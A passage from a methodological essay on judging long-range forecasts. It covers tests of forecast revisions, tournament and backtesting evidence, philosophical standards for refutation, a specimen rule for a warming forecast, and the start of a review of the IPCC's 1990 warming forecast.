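Once the outcome is known, no uncertainty remains, so the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 30% should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. If no news arrives before the outcome, the forecast has a 30% chance of rising by 0.7 and a 70% chance of falling by 0.3, which gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If early news instead moves the forecast to 50% or 10% with equal chances, that revision contributes 0.04 and the later ones contribute 0.17 on average, so the total is again 0.21.

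A forecaster who goes from 30% to 60%, 20%, 50% and then 25% has moved by 0.40 (the sum of the squared changes) while removing only 0.02 of uncertainty (measured as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability). If this happens across many questions, the forecaster is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before. Too little movement for the certainty gained suggests faults such as underreacting to news or clinging to a first opinion.

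One forecast is rarely enough to show either fault. By Augenblick and Rabin's cautious bound, a sound forecast that starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance that its total movement (the sum of its squared changes) will exceed 2.48. The forecaster would have to make sixteen moves between 30% and 70% to exceed that.

However little a single forecast moves, the small movement alone doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake. Suppose someone gives an earthquake a 30% chance of striking within ten years, with the same risk each year. If no earthquake happens, the probability falls by about three percentage points a year, and the total movement is less than 0.01. Every revision is downwards, but the forecaster has done nothing wrong, because each year also carried a 3.5% chance of a jump to 100%.

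The test works better on large collections of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to a tournament in which more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and people whose probabilities moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Random errors in reporting probabilities could explain the extra movement only if they were implausibly large.

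*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most news about a ten-year forecast is weak evidence. If the same is true of long-range forecasts, we should expect forecasters to revise too much in ordinary years and too little when something important happens.

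A similar rule applies to a central estimate. Its expected squared movement equals the fall in the forecast's variance. The Solar Cycle 25 panel narrowed its range from 95–130 in April 2019 to 105–125 that December, while the midpoint moved from 112.5 to 115. If both ranges extended one standard deviation each way, the variance fell from 306 to 100, and a typical revision would have been about 14 sunspots. The actual revision was 2.5. If revisions follow a bell curve, one that small has about a one in seven chance, so it proves little. If a panel kept narrowing its ranges this much while the midpoint moved so little, its growing confidence would be hard to justify.

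The rule works only if the forecaster states a range. If a forecaster publishes only a central estimate, even wild revisions could be sound, because nobody knows how uncertain the forecaster was. Satisfying the rule doesn't show that a forecast is right. A forecaster can satisfy it while ignoring most of the news or while updating correctly within a mistaken model.

### Predictions for earlier dates

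A model that forecasts a quantity ten years ahead often implies values for the years between, and checking these can reveal a fault early. Li and colleagues' forecast of the last solar peak had the wrong start date for the cycle, so anyone who checked that date could have doubted the method four years before the peak seemed to confirm it. The dense upper atmosphere of April 2022 gave a similar early reason to doubt the official forecast.

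When a quantity misses its forecast early, for example by being 10 units too high after three years, how much the ten-year forecast should change depends on the cause of the miss.

| Cause of the early miss | Expected miss after ten years |
|---|---|
| A temporary fluctuation that fades | about 0 |
| Random steps that add up and never reverse | 10 |
| A trend that the forecaster set too low | about 33 |

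Three years of data seldom show which cause is responsible. In the middle case, where each year's step is independent and equally uncertain, the first three years account for 30% of the variance of the ten-year result. Knowing those three steps narrows the range by only about 16%.

As with the final outcome, an intermediate prediction is a useful test only if rival forecasts differ on it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of how people forecast AI that matches humans across most tasks, proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, since nobody can yet build a track record on the final outcome. It also recommends research on which early indicators predict later capabilities. Identifying those indicators is harder than running the tournaments, because choosing an indicator is itself a long-range forecast. A model could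 predict test scores correctly for two years and still be wrong about what those scores mean for the economy.

### Tests on past data

Researchers can also give a model only the data available in, for example, 1990 and compare its forecasts with what followed. This produces decades of results in an afternoon. Lunsford and West checked long-range economic forecasts this way.

The weakness of testing a model on past data is that researchers already know what happened and can adjust the model until it fits. Suppose ten equally good models have an average error of 100, but luck makes their errors on a particular past dataset vary with a standard deviation of 10. If luck affects each model independently, the lowest error will be around 85. A researcher who publishes only that model will appear to have cut the error by 15%, but the improvement will disappear on new data.

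Machine learning researchers face this problem when they compare models for forecasting long series of data such as electricity use. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) complain that the field has become a contest to reduce error marginally on a few standard datasets. In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato and colleagues (2026) trained about 5,000 networks to compare eight models on 14 datasets. Slight changes to the set-up or the measure of error undermined the belief that newer models were better.

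Language models add another difficulty because they may already have information about the events they are supposed to predict. Several papers have used questions with known answers to argue that these models match the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on this conclusion, partly because many of the papers acknowledge that information about the outcomes may have leaked into their tests.

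A test on past data is more convincing when the method has few settings to adjust. A forecast of "no change from the latest value" has none, so its good coverage for drifting variables in Lunsford and West's study is hard to attribute to tuning. With a more flexible model, researchers can fix every setting and then test it on data not used to build it, such as records from another region. They can do this only once with the same data, because if they revise the model after seeing the result, they have begun tuning to those data too.

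### Old forecasts and a 25-year test

Forecasts published decades ago avoid the problem of hindsight, but they are hard to score. Besides the vagueness and missing probabilities described earlier, Muehlhauser found precise forecasts that nobody could check properly. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the total depends on how a city is defined, and the available sources had no figure for 2000. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources available for checking it counted from age 15, and the two sources disagreed substantially.

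Some studies also used scoring rules that didn't reward forecasters for giving their true probabilities, and few could show why one method had done better than another. Muehlhauser commissioned a new review of old long-range forecasts, but it had some of the same problems. He thought Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding them.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts from that work for up to 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a similar list and also answered 40 questions about changing borders and secession. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They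 counted four of the 1988 group as nuclear specialists and, of the 1997 group, 11 as nuclear specialists and nine as border specialists.

They used the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The two simple rules in the table are to predict no change every time, and to give every case a probability equal to how often such events actually occurred.

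| Subject and horizon | No change | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

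At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score was half that of the frequency rule, although the rule relied on a frequency nobody could have known in advance. The specialists gave an average probability of 72% where a country did go nuclear and 9% where it didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-specialists. On borders, both groups beat the simple rules, but the specialists did no better than the non-specialists.

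The nuclear result is based on less evidence than one would expect from the number of forecasts. Every case in which the event happened involved India, Pakistan or North Korea. Pakistan's 1998 tests count at all three horizons for the 1997 forecasts and at two horizons for the 1988 forecasts. Yet Tetlock and colleagues' significance test treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations.

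Sceptics could also argue that specialists merely knew which countries were trying to build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists kept their advantage when the scoring covered only the three countries that succeeded. This is a poor defence because it chooses cases by their outcomes, as in the Forecaster's Dilemma. The specialists also kept their advantage after Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which did not get a bomb, were added, and this is a better defence. They raised fewer false alarms as well, since their forecasts with a probability above 50% were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

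Readers can also check forecasts for several dates against each other on the day they appear. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within five years and the risk stays constant, its chance is 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. The forecasters' answers were somewhat closer to this pattern than to simple addition, which would give 40% and 100%. A ten-year probability below the five-year one is always a mistake, but other departures from the pattern may reflect an expected change in risk.

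### Accuracy at different horizons

Online forecasting sites hold far more results, though few are for forecasts of even five years. The research organisation Rethink Priorities collected 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record forecasts. Only 1,369 covered more than five years. Surprisingly, these had the best average Brier score, at 0.140, compared with 0.162 for predictions of less than a year.

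Rethink Priorities analysed 798 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and found a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.151 for forecasts made within a year of the answer and about 0.17 for those made earlier. The gap probably reflects differences in how easy the questions were. Someone who knows only how often the events on a list happen scores 0.25 if half of them happen, but 0.09 if one in ten does. A fair comparison follows the same question as its date approaches, and earlier work on Metaculus data suggests that accuracy then improves.

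On both sites, long-range events consistently happened less often than people predicted. Rethink Priorities fitted a correction to half of the PredictionBook data from regular users. It lowers a 50% forecast to about 45% for events less than a year away and to 32% for events more than five years away. When applied to the other half of the data, the correction gave good calibration only for the shortest horizon. It shows the direction of the error but isn't reliable enough to adjust someone's ten-year forecast.

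### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to link forecasters' short-term accuracy directly to their long-term views. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions.

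Both groups underestimated how well AI would do. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
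| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly AI improved, so much of the evidence they provide is the same. If they count as a single result, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

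The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, but this made them more accurate only on AI. A general habit of expecting fast progress would explain both results, even if the experts had no special insight into AI.

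The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

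The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on various long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about the rest of the century.

Thirty-eight questions are too few to rank individuals reliably. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) shows that even 100 may not be enough. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%, and a perfect forecaster competes with someone whose probabilities are always ten percentage points off. The perfect forecaster gets the better Brier score only 69% of the time with 38 independent questions and 82% of the time with 100.

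Such noisy scores would also make a weak link between skill and long-term views hard to detect. If skill explained 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.11, too small to detect with 169 people. A true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.22, which would probably have been large enough to detect. On those assumptions, the tournament is evidence against a strong link but provides little evidence about whether a weak one exists.

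Forecasts of AI progress made closer to the date have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts for a single year with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters were predicting over a shorter period and had already seen the progress that surprised people in 2022, so their success doesn't show that they could forecast AI ten years ahead.

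### Whether short-term skill carries over

*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions, because so much that the forecaster takes for granted can change. People who forecast a few months ahead also get quick feedback and can often succeed by expecting things to stay much the same. That habit could fail badly over decades.

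Tetlock and colleagues recognize that a single event can change which forecasters score better. In 1997, the nuclear specialists in their study put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for the other forecasters. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened. If one had happened by 2007, they would have scored worse and looked complacent.

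They reply that some slow changes are predictable despite everything that can intervene. The nuclear specialists were slightly ahead on five-year forecasts and clearly ahead on 25-year ones. A sceptic would have to be certain that whatever made the specialists accurate had stopped working to give this record no weight.

This is a fair reply, but it justifies giving short-term records only modest weight. The five-year and 25-year results overlap and concern the same subject. The evidence that skill carries over to another subject is weaker, since border specialists had no advantage even in their own field and the persuasion tournament showed no clear link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. A poor short-term record is probably more informative than a good one. Someone whose 90% ranges contain only half of next year's outcomes is unlikely to do better over ten years, but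 someone with excellent one-year ranges may still miss a change of trend.

Knowing which group is more skilled may not settle the long-range question. On average, the specialists gave an 11% chance of nuclear war by 2022 and the others gave 18%, so 25 years without one favoured the specialists' forecasts by less than 1.1 to 1. For the full century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat, 40% and 42%, so a judge would reach much the same forecast whichever group they trusted.

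The persuasion tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, when researchers can compare the same people's accuracy after about three years and after eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

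## When to call a long-range forecast refuted

A forecast that a quantity cannot exceed 120 is wrong if the result is 121, but a forecast that gives a 5% chance of exceeding 120 allows for that result. If the second forecast follows a bell curve, it also gives a tiny chance to results of 160 or 1,000, so no outcome can logically contradict it. People do reject such forecasts, often with good reason, so a judge needs grounds for treating some results as refutations and a way to decide which.

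The main answers are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose the invented forecast of 100, with a 90% range of 80 to 120, follows a bell curve, and the outcome is 125. The forecast gave an outcome of 125 or more a 2% chance. The judge may have no other forecast to compare it with, or may have a rival forecast of 130, with a 90% range of 110 to 150, published before the outcome.

### Ruling out the improbable

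In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. Probability claims are a problem for this view. Suppose someone claims that a coin is fair, and it lands heads every time. A fair coin has some chance of producing a run of any length, so the run doesn't strictly contradict the claim. Physicists would drop the claim anyway. Popper concluded that they can do so only through a "methodological decision" to treat highly improbable events as ruled out.

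Without such a decision, luck could explain anything. Particles moving at random would eventually move, for a while, just as the law of gravity requires, so someone could dismiss gravity as a long coincidence. Popper accepted that improbable things might happen, but he refused to attribute a deviation to luck if observers could reproduce it. He gave little weight to a single odd result, because nobody can go back and check whether it was a mistake.

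Popper's standard is hard to apply to slow forecasts. Other instruments might confirm the figure of 125, but nobody can run the decade again, so the forecast is not refuted, whether or not it has a rival. Refuting it would probably take several misses in the same direction, and therefore several decades. In a more helpful footnote, Popper observes that scientists usually have another hypothesis ready before they reject the old one, and that they design the decisive experiment to test a point on which the two differ.

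An older idea, *Cournot's principle*, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, does apply to single outcomes. The principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces its history. Cournot gave the example of a heavy cone balancing on its point, which is mathematically possible but, he said, physically impossible. He thought we can use probability theory to learn about the world only by ruling out events like this.

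Some later mathematicians preferred a weaker version of Cournot's principle, in which very improbable events happen only rarely over many trials. Someone judging a forecast by one outcome needs the strong version, which applies to a single trial. Bruno (2024) states in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* that an event with a probability close to 1 is nearly certain to occur in a single trial.

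The principle needs a threshold, and its supporters set very low ones. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon treated an event with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as practically certain, which puts his threshold at one in 10,000. The mathematician Émile Borel later suggested that people can neglect a chance of one in a million in human affairs. The 2% chance of an outcome of 125 or more is 200 times Buffon's threshold, so the forecast is again not refuted. Even the official forecast for Solar Cycle 25 is borderline. On the most likely reading of its range, and assuming a bell curve, it gave the actual peak a chance of one in 470,000, which is below Buffon's threshold but above Borel's.

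The event must be "singled out in advance" because, as Shafer has since pointed out, improbable events happen all the time. Some ticket will win the lottery, for example. If the quantity is continuous, every exact value has a probability of zero, including the one that occurs. Shafer's solution is the imaginary bet behind the e-value, which the judge must place before the outcome is known. A sceptic who had staked everything on a value of 125 or more would have multiplied the stake by 50, but would have won nothing by noticing afterwards that 125 was improbable. He gives no fixed score at which a forecaster loses credit, because that depends partly on the reputations of both sides.

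In 1971 the philosopher Donald Gillies turned Popper's decision into an explicit rule. The judge marks off a set of values and treats the hypothesis as falsified if the outcome is one of them. The set has to meet two conditions:

1. Its total probability under the hypothesis is small.
2. Each value in it is much less probable than the most probable value.

The first condition is not enough by itself. Under the invented forecast, the values from 99.7 to 100.3 have a total probability of 2%, so a judge could count them as refuting the forecast even though they match its central estimate. The second condition prevents this. If "small" means 5%, divided equally between high and low values, the upper line is at 123.8. An outcome of 125 then refutes the forecast, regardless of the rival.

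The choice of values remains a problem, though. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) describes the statistician Jerzy Neyman's objection that different conventions of this kind can give conflicting verdicts on the same data. The second condition also depends on the scale of measurement. If the judge expresses outcomes as percentiles of the forecast, they are all equally probable, so the rule can never reject anything. The judge therefore has to fix the scale as well as the quantity.

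### Counting only comparisons

Likelihoodists deny that giving the outcome a low probability counts against a forecast at all. Their central rule is that an outcome supports one hypothesis over another only if the first gave it a higher probability, and that the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. The philosopher Ian Hacking named this rule the *law of likelihood* in 1965. The statistician Richard Royall considered it the fundamental principle of statistical reasoning, according to *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a blog post that disputes the law.

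The invented case shows why likelihoodists judge a forecast only against a rival. Suppose the only other forecaster had said that every value from 0 to 1,000 was equally likely. The original forecast gave a result close to 125 about four times the probability that this forecaster did, so an outcome there, at the original forecast's 2% point, supports the original by about 4 to 1. When the rival is the forecast of 130, the same outcome supports the rival by 7.6 to 1.

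Bayesians also compare forecasts, but they start from how credible each one was before the outcome. The best-known defence in the philosophy of science is by Howson and Urbach (2005), in *Scientific reasoning*. They understand probabilities as subjective assessments of credibility, as *The Duhem Problem* (2018) explains. A judge who thought the forecast and its rival equally credible would now give the forecast a 12% chance of being the better one. A judge who had given it a 90% chance before the outcome would still give it 54%. Neither judge needs to call it refuted, and *From Observations to Hypotheses* (2004) recommends ranking the possible explanations by credibility instead of trying to falsify one of them.

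If no one has published a rival forecast, a Bayesian has to estimate how probable an outcome of 125 would have been if the forecast was wrong. A ten-year forecast can be wrong in many ways, and the estimate depends on which ones are considered, so two reasonable judges could give very different answers.

Comparisons have their own weakness, because once the outcome is known, anyone can invent a rival that fits it perfectly. *Excursion 1 Tour II* (2019), an excerpt from a book by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, gives the example of a promotional letter about stocks that all went up. The hypothesis that the firm's method always picks winners gives this record a probability of 100%, but the firm may have left out the losers. A Bayesian can reply that such a hypothesis had little credibility beforehand, but a likelihoodist can't, because the law of likelihood doesn't factor in prior credibility.

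By 1972 Hacking had also stopped believing that the same ratio always stood for the same amount of support, according to *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014). This is a good reason to treat 7.6 to 1 as a useful rough guide rather than a precise measurement, particularly when it depends on the assumed shape of two curves.

### Whether the test would have exposed an error

Jones and Ricketts describe Mayo's account of a *severe test* in *Reconciling the signal and noise of atmospheric warming on decadal timescales*. In that account, a claim passes if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that fit the claim less well if the claim were false.

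Suppose the claim is that the forecast was too low. If the forecast was right, there was a 98% chance of an outcome below 125, which would have fit the claim less well. The claim therefore passes a fairly severe test, even without a rival forecast. More specific claims are less well supported. If the forecaster was right about the spread, the corresponding chance is 89% for the claim that the centre should have been above 110, 66% for above 120, and only 34% for above 130. The outcome is good evidence that the forecast was too low but poor evidence that the rival's figure was not too high. It could also mean that the forecaster's range was too narrow, which a single outcome cannot rule out.

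If the judge looked through 20 independent forecasts and picked this one because it had the worst result, the 98% falls to 67%, because the chance of finding at least one such outcome was 33% even if all 20 were sound. The likelihood ratio stays at 7.6 to 1 however the judge found the forecast. Mayo and the likelihoodists disagree mainly about whether this kind of selection should matter. Mayo has the better argument for judging forecasts, because people tend to examine old forecasts closely only when something has gone wrong.

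A test can also be severe against one alternative and useless against another. Jones and Ricketts complain that climate researchers have tested a steady warming trend against no trend, but never thoroughly against warming that comes in sudden steps. They ran six tests and concluded that steps fit better. That conclusion is open to doubt because steps, like broken trends, fit noise easily, but the complaint is reasonable. Rejecting "no warming" does little to show whether warming is steady. *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science* (2014) draws a similar distinction between testing a hypothesis by its own predictions and claiming support for it by rejecting a different one. Likewise, a forecast of 0.45°C of warming has not passed a test of that figure just because the world got warmer.

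| Approach | Outcome of 125, no rival | Outcome of 125, rival forecast of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Not refuted, because nobody can reproduce the result | Not refuted |
| Cournot's principle | Not refuted, because 2% is too probable | Not refuted |
| Gillies, with a 5% limit | Refuted | Refuted |
| Likelihoodists | No verdict | 7.6 to 1 in favour of the rival |
| Bayesians, starting from even odds | Depends on the assumed alternatives | Chance that the forecast is better falls to 12% |
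| Mayo | Good evidence that it was too low | The same, but poor evidence for a centre above 130 |

The approaches disagree most when there is no rival forecast. If someone has published a rival in advance, the last four approaches all count the result against the original forecast, though only Gillies would call it a refutation. The first two approaches require much stronger evidence than one decade can usually provide.

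### Blaming a condition, the range or the definition

When a forecast misses, the forecaster can nearly always find something else to blame. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a theory alone. They derive a prediction from the theory together with assumptions about the circumstances and the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is false. Popper agreed, and thought that deciding which one to change was often a matter of scientific instinct.

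A judge can sometimes calculate, rather than guess, how much an outcome should lower confidence in a forecaster's model and in the forecast's stated condition, such as a path of emissions. Suppose that before the outcome, the judge gave the model an 80% chance of being sound and the condition an independent 70% chance of holding. Suppose also that an outcome of 125 or more had a 2% chance if the model was sound and the condition held, and a 30% chance otherwise. After such an outcome, the model's chance of being sound falls to 58% and the condition's chance of having held falls to 37%. The condition's chance falls further because it was more doubtful beforehand.

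But the judge can usually look up whether the condition held. If it did, the probability that the model is sound falls from 80% to 21%. If it didn't, the probability goes back to 80%, because on these assumptions a high outcome was then equally likely whether or not the model was sound. In that case, the forecaster is right to say that the forecast wasn't tested.

The excuse that a condition of the forecast failed is legitimate if the forecaster stated the condition at the outset, records other than the outcome show that it failed, and the failure was large enough to explain the miss. The Coalinga earthquake does not excuse the Parkfield forecast, because it could explain only a small part of the delay. Judges should make the same correction when it hurts the forecast. If an unexpected eruption can excuse a forecast for a decade that turned out cooler than predicted, it must also count against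 a forecast that was right only because the eruption cooled the decade.

Popper would accept a new assumption made to save a theory only if it made the theory easier to test. A forecaster who blames a cool decade on an eruption could say that temperatures will recover within three years of the dust clearing, which gives the judge something new to check. Popper's example of an unacceptable assumption was FitzGerald and Lorentz's hypothesis that moving objects contract slightly, which they had introduced to explain the failure of the Michelson-Morley experiment. He wrote that the hypothesis had no testable consequences, but later admitted that this was a mistake. Since Popper misjudged a well-known case, a judge should ask what a new assumption predicts before dismissing it as untestable.

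A second way to avoid calling a forecast refuted is to widen its range afterwards. After an outcome of 125, the forecaster might say that a range of 60 to 140 would have been more realistic. That may well be true, and they should use the wider range next time, but the old forecast still missed. The new range hasn't been tested, because the forecaster already knew the result when choosing it. Recalculating an old range from the data available at the time, as was done for Parkfield, can explain why the forecast failed but doesn't change the fact that it did.

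The third is to redefine the quantity. This is legitimate if the reason is unrelated to the result and the change applies equally to every forecast. The new sunspot scale of 2015 met both requirements, but Paul Ehrlich's change of subject after losing his bet on metal prices did not. The planet's capacity to withstand human impacts might have been a better subject for a bet in 1980, but raising it afterwards could not change the result. Popper's rule for changed definitions works well here. Under it, a theory whose definitions have changed is a new theory and must be tested from the beginning.

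### What a fair test needs

The disagreements between philosophers suggest a standard that a judge can use without settling them. A result should count as a refutation only if it was unlikely under the forecast and likely under a rival forecast published beforehand. The judge must also write down the rejection rule before the outcome. By the chosen date, the difference between the two forecasts must be large compared with the noise and other uncertainties, or the test will probably fail to reject the forecast even if the rival is right.

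This rule is stricter than Gillies's, because it requires a rival, but more lenient than Popper's, because one outcome can be enough. It could miss a forecast that failed in a way nobody had imagined. A judge can guard against that with a second rule, which rejects the forecast, even without a rival, after any result it gave less than, say, a one in 1,000 chance. By that second rule, an outcome of 138 would refute the invented forecast.

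The judge can check the third condition with simple arithmetic. Suppose both forecasts follow bell curves, and the judge wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the forecast and about a 20% chance of wrongly sparing it. The central estimates must then differ by at least:

1.645 × σ₁ + 0.84 × σ₂

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the forecast and σ₂ that of the rival. With 90% ranges, the rival's central estimate must lie outside the forecast's range by about a quarter of the width of the rival's own range. The rival forecast of 130 just about meets this requirement. A rival forecast of 110 with the same spread would fall far short, since the test would wrongly fail to refute the original forecast about 80% of the time.

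A narrow forecast is easier to test than a wide one, even against a vague alternative. If the solar-cycle panel meant its margin of ten as one standard deviation, a judge in 2019 could have set a rule to reject the forecast if the peak fell outside 95 to 135. That rule had a 5% chance of rejecting the forecast if it was sound, and only a 15% chance of failing to reject it if the benchmark from past cycles was right instead. The forecast that used the last peak and the usual spread of changes was more realistic, but a similar rule would have failed to reject it 90% of the time if the benchmark was right, so one peak could hardly have tested it against the benchmark.

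### A specimen rule

The complete forecast given earlier, issued in January 2027, was for 0.45°C of warming from 2011–2020 to 2031–2040, with a 90% range of 0.25 to 0.65°C, provided no volcano erupts on the scale of Pinatubo.

Suppose a rival expects warming of 0.35°C per decade, which is close to the faster of the disputed estimates of the present rate. Twenty years separate the middle of the two periods, so the rival's central estimate is 0.70°C. Give it a 90% range of 0.60 to 0.80°C, and suppose that both forecasts follow bell curves. The rule could then read:

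> The forecast is refuted if the average for 2031 to 2040 is at least 0.65°C above the average for 2011 to 2020. If the average is below that threshold and an eruption on the scale of Pinatubo has occurred since January 2027, there is no verdict.

The second sentence treats the two directions differently because a large eruption, which cools the surface, could explain too little warming but not too much.

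If the forecast is right, the rule has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the rival is right and no such eruption occurs, the rule has a 21% chance of failing to reject the forecast. The table shows how these chances change with the threshold the judge chooses, and gives the likelihood ratio for an outcome exactly at each threshold.

| Reject at or above | Chance of wrongly rejecting | Chance of wrongly sparing | Ratio in favour of the rival, on the line |
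|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60°C | 11% | 5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| **0.65°C** | **5%** | **21%** | **5.5 to 1** |
| 0.70°C | 2% | 50% | 17 to 1 |

The last column is there because low error rates don't guarantee strong evidence. *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence* gives an extreme example of a test that has a 5% chance of rejecting a hypothesis if it is true and no chance of keeping it if it is false. Yet the test rejects the hypothesis after a result that is ten times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative. With a line at 0.60°C, the judge might similarly reject the forecast after a result that hardly favoured the rival. At 0.65°C, even the weakest result that leads to rejection favours the rival by more than 5 to 1.

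An outcome below the line can support either the forecast or its rival. At 0.55°C, the likelihood ratio would favour the forecast by about 7.5 to 1, which is reasonable support. At 0.62°C, it would favour the rival by about 2 to 1. The forecast would not be refuted under the rule, but it would be fair to call the test inconclusive.

An earlier date would also make a wrong forecast harder to reject. If the judge used the average of 2027 to 2036, the two warming rates would have only 16 years to diverge, and the central estimates would be 0.20°C apart instead of 0.25. With ranges of the same width, a rule with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the forecast would fail to reject it half the time if it were wrong. Waiting four more years reduces the chance of that failure to 21%.

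This rule tests the forecast only against faster warming. A judge who also wants to test it against a slowdown needs a second rival and a second line. Putting that line at 0.25°C would raise the total chance of wrongly rejecting the forecast to 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the judge would have to move the lines out to about 0.21 and 0.69°C, which would raise the chance of failing to reject the forecast if the faster rival is right to about 43%.

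## A worked verdict: the 1990 forecast of global warming

In 1990 the IPCC's first assessment of climate research forecast how fast the world would warm. Thirty-five years have now passed, long enough to judge the forecast at several dates. The world warmed more slowly than the central estimate, but much of the gap arose because greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate grew more slowly than the forecast assumed.

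### What the IPCC forecast

The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* forecast that if emissions followed a path called "Business-as-Usual", the average global temperature would rise by about 0.3°C per decade over the next century, with an "uncertainty range" of 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade. By 2025, the temperature would be about 1°C higher than when the forecast was made. The IPCC added that the rise would not be steady.

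These figures are rounded. A rise of 1°C in 35 years is 0.29°C per decade, and the report's best estimate for 2030, 1.1°C in 40 years, is 0.275°C per decade. The summary also didn't specify a dataset or define the "present value".

Judges have even disagreed about which document to test. Pielke first used a 1992 supplement in which, he wrote, the IPCC had lowered its projections. Some correspondents told him this was too kind to the IPCC, and Gavin Schmidt also objected. Pielke (2008), *Updated Chart*, went back to the 1990 report, which is the right choice for a forecast issued in 1990.

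The IPCC gave no probability for the range, as it later acknowledged (IPCC, 2007). The summary describes the rise of 1°C by 2025 as "likely", but the IPCC had not yet defined that word as a probability above 66%. The summary presents 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade as a range and calls it a "subjective assessment" of uncertainty about how the climate would respond, though Pielke took the outer curves on the IPCC's chart for separate forecasts.

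The range therefore covers only some of the possible sources of error. The IPCC left out uncertainty about how emissions would change the amount of gas in the air, although its models' estimates of the rise in carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2070 differed by almost a factor of two. It also calculated the range for a given emissions path.

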